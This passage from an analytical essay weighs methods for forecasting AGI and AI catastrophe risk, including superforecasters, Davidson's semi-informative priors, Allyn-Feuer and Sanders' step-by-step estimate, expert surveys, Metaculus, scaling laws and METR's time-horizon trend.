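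They also separate accuracy from caution. Accuracy is how well someone can tell real threats from false ones, while caution is how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a real threat. In their illustration, an ordinary forecaster who wants to catch half of the real threats will also raise the alarm in 31% of the cases where there is no threat, compared with 16% for a superforecaster. To catch 99% of the threats, the ordinary forecaster would have to raise false alarms in 96% of such cases and the superforecaster in 90%. Superforecasting therefore helps much less in the situation that worries Taleb, where missing a single threat could be disastrous.

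Both sides' arguments are incomplete. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can judge very rare events, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect their advantage to shrink as events become rarer. Taleb and colleagues accept that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous, but to reject those warnings they need some idea of which catastrophes are too improbable to worry about. Otherwise, anyone could stop genetically modified crops or a particle collider by telling a frightening story about them.

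#### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a similar objection to estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable ...* (2024), they accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle. But they argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on these estimates, because the forecasters cannot justify them in any of the three usual ways.

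- *Past cases.* Insurers estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, the set of similar cases in the past. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too unlike the loss of control over an advanced AI to serve as one.
- *Theory.* Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, much as seismologists do with earthquakes. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and government.
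- *Track record.* A forecaster who has done well on elections has not shown any skill at forecasting extinction.

Forecasters disagree about the probability of extinction from AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

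Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring could not expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would have the better Brier score.

That figure is so high mainly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck between the two sets hide the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, as they can in a tournament, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that are really one-in-a-million, probably none will happen, but if the 1%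 forecasts were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one. So researchers could test forecasts of rare events by asking about many of them. They would still have to show that skill at forecasting, say, bridge collapses and volcanic eruptions carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reference classes seems right there.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for Metaculus, defends using such probabilities in policy. A government that ignores them still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, and its decision will imply some view of how likely the risk is. This is a reason to make the judgment explicit, but it does not make a 3% estimate better founded than a 0.3% one.

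Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting how much of an estimate is ignorance. In one example, you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence's support for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6, because one of the six faces definitely has a star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two faces definitely lack one. The obvious probability, based on the faces you have seen, is 1/3.

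By this method, an expert who gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe could mean very different things. The expert might have evidence worth 0.25 for it, evidence worth 0.75 against it, and no ignorance. Or the figures might be 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, with the same one-to-three ratio of evidence for to evidence against. Giving all three figures would make it clearer what experts disagree about. But someone still has to estimate them, and without a shared way of measuring evidence, experts may disagree about their ignorance as much as they did about the probability.

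#### When experts give different numbers

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reject such numbers more generally in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They distinguish puzzles, which have a definite answer, from mysteries, where it is unclear even what to ask. One of their main examples is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Before the raid, some of President Obama's advisers put the probability that bin Laden was in the house in Abbottabad as low as 30% or 40%, and one put it at 95%. Obama found that these numbers obscured the uncertainty, and told the meeting the odds were about fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he was right to ignore the calculations and ask what was going on.

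Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser examined the same case in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) and came to a different conclusion. They argue that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single estimate, and that doing so is clearer. Analysts should separately report the estimate's resilience, meaning how far it might move if they collected more information. An estimate of 60% would be a reason to keep watching the house if new information could change it substantially, and a reason to decide if not.

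Kay and King's example does not support their argument well. Whether bin Laden was in the house was a puzzle in their sense, since he either was or was not there, and "fifty-fifty" is itself a probability. Their argument is stronger when people cannot say what would count as an answer. Forecasts on a question like "Will the raid make the region more stable?" cannot be scored until someone defines stability, and the definition may leave out what mattered.

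### A reason or an excuse?

People on internet forums about AI risk argue over whether "Knightian uncertainty" is a good reason to withhold a probability. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) says that many of these arguments are misunderstandings. He describes a person who says that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%, and a listener who replies that nobody can forecast so confidently. The first person is reporting what their model of the world implies, but the listener expects them to have allowed for the chance that the model is wrong. They end up arguing about how much anyone can know instead of discussing the model.

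Ngo thinks the listener has a point. If someone two hundred years ago had been asked to name the fastest-moving science of 2023, they would have gone through all the sciences they could think of, but could hardly have thought of computer science. He suggests dividing a credence between yes, no and "this is the wrong question". To decide how much to give the last option, a forecaster can consider how long they have studied the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. On his account, a forecaster can still give a probability under Knightian uncertainty, although the uncertainty changes what that probability is.

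Some replies to Ngo's post are less sympathetic. One commenter accepts an appeal to Knightian uncertainty only when it comes with an argument that others can attack. Their example is pinball, where someone can calculate how many bounces it takes for small errors to make prediction impossible. Saying only that the future of AI has too many possibilities gives an opponent nothing to check. Another commenter objects that pinball is not Knightian, because we can calculate how the uncertainty grows. A better example, they suggest, is a hidden bonus that releases extra balls when the ball hits the bumpers in a certain order. The objection is fair, but a player who suspects hidden bonuses can still give a reason, such as that other machines by the same maker have them.

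Unknown factors often affect some hypotheses more than others, so they can change which one we should think most likely. A third commenter claims that they affect all hypotheses equally and should only make us less confident. But surprises delay far more building projects than they speed up, so a builder can guess that the next surprise will cause a delay without knowing what it will be. Unknown factors don't always favour the reassuring answer, either. Someone who distrusts their own model of AI has to fall back on an earlier view of the risk, which could be high or low.

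The appeal to uncertainty is most suspect when people use it selectively. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of extinction from AI, but also that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase that risk. A reader commented on their essay that if there is too much uncertainty to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about the effect of restrictions on it.

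## What kind of question is "Will AGI be developed?"

Pilditch says we may be able to estimate whether anyone will develop AGI, but we cannot predict who will do it, or where, how or when. "Whether" can mean whether anyone will ever develop AGI, or whether anyone will do so by a given date, such as 2040.

A forecast that something will happen eventually is almost impossible to prove wrong, though it can be proved right. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will come eventually can keep waiting if it has not come by 2200. A forecast with a date succeeds or fails by that date, so other people can score it.

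Forecasts for several dates also imply a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040 is giving it a 30% chance of arriving in the ten years between. Forecasts for the end of every year would give a probability for each year. So if Pilditch accepts a probability that AGI will arrive by 2040, he also has to accept probabilities for when it will arrive, even if nobody can name the year.

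People can ask who will develop AGI, where and how in more or less detail. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model between 17 November and 11 December 2025 that briefly claimed the top place in capability rankings. A forecaster who expects AGI within two or three years can put most of the probability on a few companies like these, and therefore on the United States. A forecaster who expects it in 2060 cannot, because the company that develops it may not exist yet, as OpenAI and Anthropic did not in 2010. It is also easier to guess that the first AGI will be a large neural network than to say how it will work, particularly if it depends on the kind of undiscovered idea Popper had in mind.

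### Many developers, many routes

AGI by 2040 looks like a typical future because many different paths lead to it. Anyone could develop AGI, by any method, and the forecast would be fulfilled, just as any large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay region would fulfil the US Geological Survey's forecast.

The history of invention gives this view some support. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because the others stopped work when they read the result.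 If he was right, someone in 1870 could have expected a telephone without having heard of Bell.

But a list of multiple discoveries leaves out the discoveries that nobody made. Merton and a colleague examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance gives much the same proportions. If possible discoveries have one discoverer each on average, and the number varies at random, then for every 179 with two discoverers there should be about 60 with three and 15 with four. The same process leaves 37% of possible discoveries with no discoverer. Someone may make them later, so Price's point casts more doubt on the claim that AGI will be developed by 2040 than on the claim that it will ever be developed.

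It can be easier to forecast whether AGI will be developed than who will develop it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten organisations are trying to build AGI by 2040, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of how the others do. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten are equally likely to be first, the chance that a particular one is first is only about 6.5%.

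Now suppose there is also a 50% chance of an obstacle that would stop all ten, such as a flaw in a method they all use. The chance that at least one succeeds falls from 65% to 33%, and adding more organisations could not raise it above 50%. Part of this fall is because each organisation is now less likely to succeed. If each instead has a 20% chance when there is no obstacle, its overall chance is still 10%, but the shared obstacle still lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 65% to 45%.

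Many alchemists in many countries tried to turn lead into gold, but the number of attempts did not improve their chances because no chemical process can do it. AI companies may also share obstacles, since they train similar kinds of neural network and depend on the same few suppliers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, warn that sanctions after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would stop most of the world's production of AI chips. To judge how likely AGI is, a forecaster therefore needs to count the approaches that could fail independently, and there may be far fewer of those than there are companies.

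### Is the end easier to predict than the steps?

Some people, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, make the bolder claim that it can be easier to predict where AI development will end than the steps on the way. His defenders compare this to predicting the climate. We cannot forecast the weather two months ahead, but we can say something about the climate in 2100.

The comparison with climate supports only the view that coarse descriptions are easier to forecast than detailed ones, not the view that late events are easier to forecast than early ones. The climate is easier to forecast than the weather because it is an average, not because it is further away. Scientists' forecasts of the climate in 2040 are usually less uncertain than their forecasts for 2100, since emissions have less time to depart from what they assumed.

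If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which second it will decay, but the chance that it will survive for an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Someone who watches a beginner play a strong chess program can't predict the moves but can be sure who will win. There is good reason to expect these outcomes, because physicists have measured the half-life and the program has won many games.

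The usual reason to expect AGI is that human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, just as birds show that flight is possible. That is a fairly good argument that someone could build AGI eventually, but it is almost no help in predicting when. Leonardo da Vinci studied birds and drew flying machines about four hundred years before the Wright brothers flew.

A theory that predicts an outcome should also predict some of the steps towards it, so that people can check the theory while it is still useful. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, even without knowing its colour. Similarly, someone who is confident of AGI by 2035 should be able to name a few things that will probably have happened by 2030.

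### One event, with no agreed comparison

The first AGI can arrive only once, and nobody can calculate its probability as they can for a single roll of a die. The alternative is to find a reference class, but people disagree about which to use. When Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked for one, his reviewers suggested ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. They also suggested hard business problems, and the time from the first idea for a machine to a working version, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Some of these took decades and others may never happen.

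People also disagree about what would count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues list several definitions, including these:

- AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people (close to the definition in OpenAI's charter).
- AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- AI that matches a well-educated adult in ten areas such as reasoning and memory. On one such scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.
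- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

They also distinguish the moment when such a system first exists, perhaps inside one company, from its widespread use and its economic effects. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Some researchers think that there is no threshold to forecast, because AI can be expert at programming but poor at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues reply that if AGI has to match experts at *every* task, the threshold is clear enough, even if progress towards it is hard to measure. A system that beats people at 80% of tasks may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% are. Their reply answers the objection for the strictest definitions, but not for "most economically valuable work", because people can disagree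 about what "most" includes.

### Davidson: learning from years of failure

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson tried to estimate the probability of AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how good AI systems are. He imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956 and who learns each year how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

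He began with the rule for a coin of unknown bias, treating each year as a toss and AGI as heads. After n years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%.

But the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in 1957 and a 91% chance within the first ten years. Nobody with any knowledge of ambitious research projects should have believed that. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number. If p is the chance that the first year would succeed, the chance for the next year after n failures is

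1/(n + 1/p)

Suppose that p is 1/300 and nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, which makes 70 years of failure. The chance for 2027 is then 1/370, or 0.27%. To find the chance over ten years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each: 369/370 × 370/371 × ... × 378/379. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 369/379, so the chance of success is 10/379, or 2.6%. The formula gives these results for other starting points:

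| Chance in the first year (p) | 1957–1966, as seen from 1956 | 2027, after 70 failures | 2027–2036 | 2027–2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 1.4% | 12% | 58% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 0.59% | 5.6% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 0.27% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

Seventy failures greatly reduce the yearly chance for someone who started at 50%, but only from 0.33% to 0.27% for someone who started at 1/300. A person who expected AGI to be very hard has learned little from its absence. The long wait is therefore only weak evidence that AGI will never come, and the answer depends mostly on the choice of p.

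Davidson chose p by comparing AGI with four groups of past or hoped-for developments. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. In his examples, physicists went from not knowing about the strong nuclear force in 1930 to building an atomic bomb by 1945, and engineers went from the first powered flight to the Moon in under seventy years. He thought such a field should have at least a 5% chance of success in its first fifty years, which implies a p of at least 1/1,000. He admits that he picked his examples from fields that succeeded.

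Davidson next considered technologies that transformed work and society, of which he counted only two, farming and the industrial revolution. Even after allowing for today's faster technical progress, he concluded that p should be no more than 1/100. He gave little weight to a comparison with other exciting technologies, and the least to one with famous mathematical conjectures. His preferred range for p was 1/1,000 to 1/100, and about 1/300 if he had to choose one value.

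#### What counts as a try?

The isolated forecaster also has to decide what to count as a try. If each calendar year is one try, a year in which ten thousand people work on AI counts the same as a year in which a hundred do. Davidson also used two other measures. The number of researchers in a scientific field typically grows by about 4% a year, so he counted each 4% increase in AI researchers as one try. He estimated that their number was growing by 11% a year, which gives nearly three tries a year. He then counted each 20% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems as one try, on the rough assumption that 5% more computing power helps as much as 1% more researchers.

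With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers and 15% when he counted computing power. He combined these with other versions, including a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

Davidson's model treats research as a series of coin tosses, although one discovery prepares the way for the next. He also tested a model in which several steps have to happen in order. After a few decades, it gave yearly chances within a factor of two of the original model's, because someone who does not know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does. The coin-toss assumption therefore seems to matter less than the choice of p.

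The omission of evidence about AI itself matters more. Davidson thought it made his near-term estimates too high, because the AI systems of the time were far from AGI, but it may now make them too low. Sarma and colleagues report that in February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as instrumental in creating itself. Davidson also made what he considered a conservative assumption that spending on computing power for a single system would reach $1 billion by 2036. By 2025 the largest technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. That pays for much more than one system, but it suggests that tries have been coming faster than he assumed. His estimate is best used as a starting point, which the forecaster then updates with what the person in isolation did not know.

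### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the opposite approach and listed what would have to happen. They entered their essay in a contest on AI that Open Philanthropy ran, and asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043, at or below the cost of human labour, and at scale. They called this transformative AGI. It is a demanding target, because nearly all valuable work includes physical work and therefore requires robots. They estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

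| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
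| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

The result, 0.4%, was far below the 10% to 45% that the contest's judges gave for AGI by 2043. The 16% estimate for running cost lowers it most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They thought computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years.

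One success was enough in the example of the ten organisations, but here all ten steps have to succeed, so almost any list this long will produce a low probability. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give only 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and consider whether they might have ignored other routes to AGI, or estimated a step without properly assuming that the earlier steps had happened. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover different routes, and that they adjusted the later estimates. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours, but would also face a higher risk of war.

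This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not make the result robust. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were too pessimistic about every step, and the real chance of failure at each is half of what they thought, the product rises from 0.4% to 12%. Such a shared bias is quite possible, because several of the steps depend on how much early AI systems would help with the rest. If those systems help engineers to design better chips and robots, the estimates for running costs, robots and production should all rise together. Much of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion depends on their doubt that AI would speed up hardware development quickly.

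Their definition also accounts for part of the result. Their figures imply a 24% chance that someone invents the algorithms and a way for AGI to learn quickly. Multiplying that by the chances of avoiding regulation, war and the other disruptions leaves about 9%. That is roughly the chance of developing a system that many people would already call AGI, but that is too expensive, and has too few chips and robots, to do most of the world's work.

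### Forecasts in 2026

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues published the 2023 survey in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On Metaculus, anyone can forecast when a system will meet a published list of tests. The dates in the table are medians, meaning that the forecast gives AGI an even chance of arriving by then:

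| Source | What has to happen | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
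| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI passes a set of mostly academic and language tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI also passes harder tests, including one of robotics | October 2032 | None |

The Institute's dates are conditional on AGI coming this century, so the overall chance of AGI by any of those dates is lower. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If there is an even chance that AGI comes by 2050 given that it comes this century, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%.

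The two AI Impacts dates are harder to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to automate every occupation, yet the second date is 69 years later. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents who give such different answers to nearly the same question do not have a resilient credence.

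The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the story's co-authors, explains that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for this "intelligence explosion", but his median was already 2028. Other team members' medians were as late as the early 2030s. The most likely year can still be improbable, just as 1,000 heads in a row was the most likely sequence for the biased coin. A story with a named year and hundreds of details is even less probable, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the group's forecast.

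That forecast has changed several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By then, Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI was about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update from November 2026; according to its title, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All". A date that moves from 2028 to about 2030 and back to 2027 in under two years is fragile, even if it is sensible to revise forecasts when evidence arrives and these forecasts did not all concern exactly the same milestone.

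#### How good are the methods?

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting AGI. (Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of the human researchers, who checked it and corrected some invented citations.) Surveys record the beliefs of people who know the technology but may have no skill at forecasting. Forecasting websites respond quickly to news and have a good record on short-term questions, but they need precise tests to settle each question. These tests tend to be easier to meet than AGI in the broad sense, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

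Other researchers estimate how much computing power AGI needs, often based on the human brain, and project when someone will be able to afford it. The best-known such model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020, gave a median date of about 2050. Small changes in the assumptions about the brain can move such dates by decades. Forecasts that extend trends in computing power or test scores start from real measurements, but those measurements cannot show whether the trend will continue or lead to AGI.

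Sarma and colleagues rated the main signals by how consistent and independent they are. Growth in computing power, the amount of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates received a high rating. The continuation of scaling laws, by which AI models improve regularly as developers use more computing power and data, received a medium rating. Specific dates for AGI received a low rating because they depend heavily on assumptions and nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, which has not yet happened.

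The shift towards earlier dates may not deserve its high rating. The Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the AI Impacts median moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Forecasters who use different methods still read one another's work and react to the same new models, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A long run of changes in one direction also suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly at first, because forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier again should do so at once.

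### Is the uncertainty deep?

For Lempert and colleagues, it is enough that the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes is unknown or in dispute.

Researchers disagree about the model of how AI develops. Some think that more computing power and data, with modest improvements to current methods, will be enough for AGI. Others think that current systems lack something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect. Researchers also disagree about what happens once AI does much of the research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided on whether an intelligence explosion could happen and when.

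New data have not ended the dispute. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect AGI sooner. The same month, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than such forecasts assume.

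Forecasters don't agree on the probabilities either, even when the deadline is distant. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 80%. These figures aren't fully comparable, because Davidson deliberately ignored progress in AI and defined AGI differently. But the experts who did consider that progress have no agreed method for turning it into a probability.

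The development of AGI by 2040 is therefore a coarse outcome without a trusted probability, like the world's population in 2300. On present evidence, Pilditch is wrong to count it as an example of quantified uncertainty. He is right that it is easier to forecast than who will build AGI and how, since it includes every developer and method. People can at least assign it a probability, compare their reasons and find out in 2040 whose forecast was closer.

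People also disagree about the value of AGI, which some expect to cure diseases and others expect to end in catastrophe. Such a disagreement would not matter for most forecasts. Earthquakes, for example, happen whether or not anyone wants them. But AGI will exist only if people decide to build it and others do not stop them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that regulation would prevent transformative AGI by 2043, and their estimate is partly a forecast of what voters and governments will want.

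What they want may depend on the forecasts themselves. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip makers came to treat as a target because falling behind it meant losing to competitors. A widely believed forecast that AGI is close could attract money that brings it sooner, or alarm governments into delaying it. There are no past cases from which to estimate which effect would be larger.

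## How well have forecasts about AI fared on each kind of question?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many narrower forecasts about AI can now be scored. Some were about the general pace of progress. Others were about which company would lead, what year an AI would pass some test, or what method would enable it to pass. If Pilditch's rule held for AI, the forecasts of pace should have done well and the rest badly. The record is more mixed, partly because the pace of progress has been hard to measure.

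### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one, in a vast amount of text. Its *loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6. Researchers sometimes quote *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model would have a perplexity of 10, the same as a model that always gave equal probability to ten tokens, including the right one.

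In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C the computing power. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, whether the model is small or large. Researchers call rules of this kind scaling laws. Later versions add a minimum that no amount of computing power can get below, since nobody could guess every next word. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power.

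Loss is predictable for much the same reasons as the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. It is an average over billions of words, so no single word matters much, and the training method stays the same from the small models to the large one.

But users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) pointed out that developers could predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. In one of their examples, adding three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They thought this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities would shape the industry, because predictable improvement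 attracts investment while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what a released model will do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a test consists of sums with ten-digit answers, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it will answer 0.1% of the sums correctly. At 70% per digit it will answer 3% correctly, at 90% it will answer 35%, and at 98% it will answer 82%. The model improves steadily, but its score rises sharply near the end. Someone who had counted correct digits would have seen the steady improvement and expected the jump.

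This explains some of the surprises but not all of them. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on predicting large models from small ones, choosing the score carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it. On some tasks, larger models do worse, either throughout or for a while before improving. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple linear law, after rescaling, only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the predictions, but still describes reliable prediction as a challenge. If an ability appears only above a certain size, all the smaller models look equally bad at it, so their scores don't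 show that it is coming.

*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports a more encouraging result, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in 2025. If two models learned from the same text, their losses are a good guide to their abilities, even if the models differ in size and design. This condition is hard to meet because companies keep changing the text they use. They also train models further after the word-guessing stage, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can shift performance substantially even when the computing power used in the first stage stays the same. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity may be a good measure of how well the models predict text, but it would be risky to use it to forecast when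 a model will be able to do a particular job.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures abilities in a more familiar unit, the time that a task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve to the AI's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. If k is 1, an AI with a horizon of two hours will succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, since AIs usually finish much faster than people do.

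In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They added that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Anyone who forecast that this exponential growth would continue was right. In the next set of estimates, GPT-5 (August 2025) had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a horizon of 320 minutes.

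The rate is much less certain. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its tasks, increasing their number from 170 to 228, and estimated the doubling time again. The answer depends on both the tasks and the years that one includes:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old estimates for the earliest models) |
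| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and raised them for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5), which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but says it had no strict rule for choosing them.

These differences grow quickly when someone extrapolates. A horizon that starts at 320 minutes will reach about 19 hours after a year if it doubles every 196 days, 37 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 92 hours if it doubles every 89 days. After two years, the highest forecast is more than 20 times the lowest.

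Well-informed people's forecasts have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours on the tasks METR was using at the time. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years, without very large jumps.

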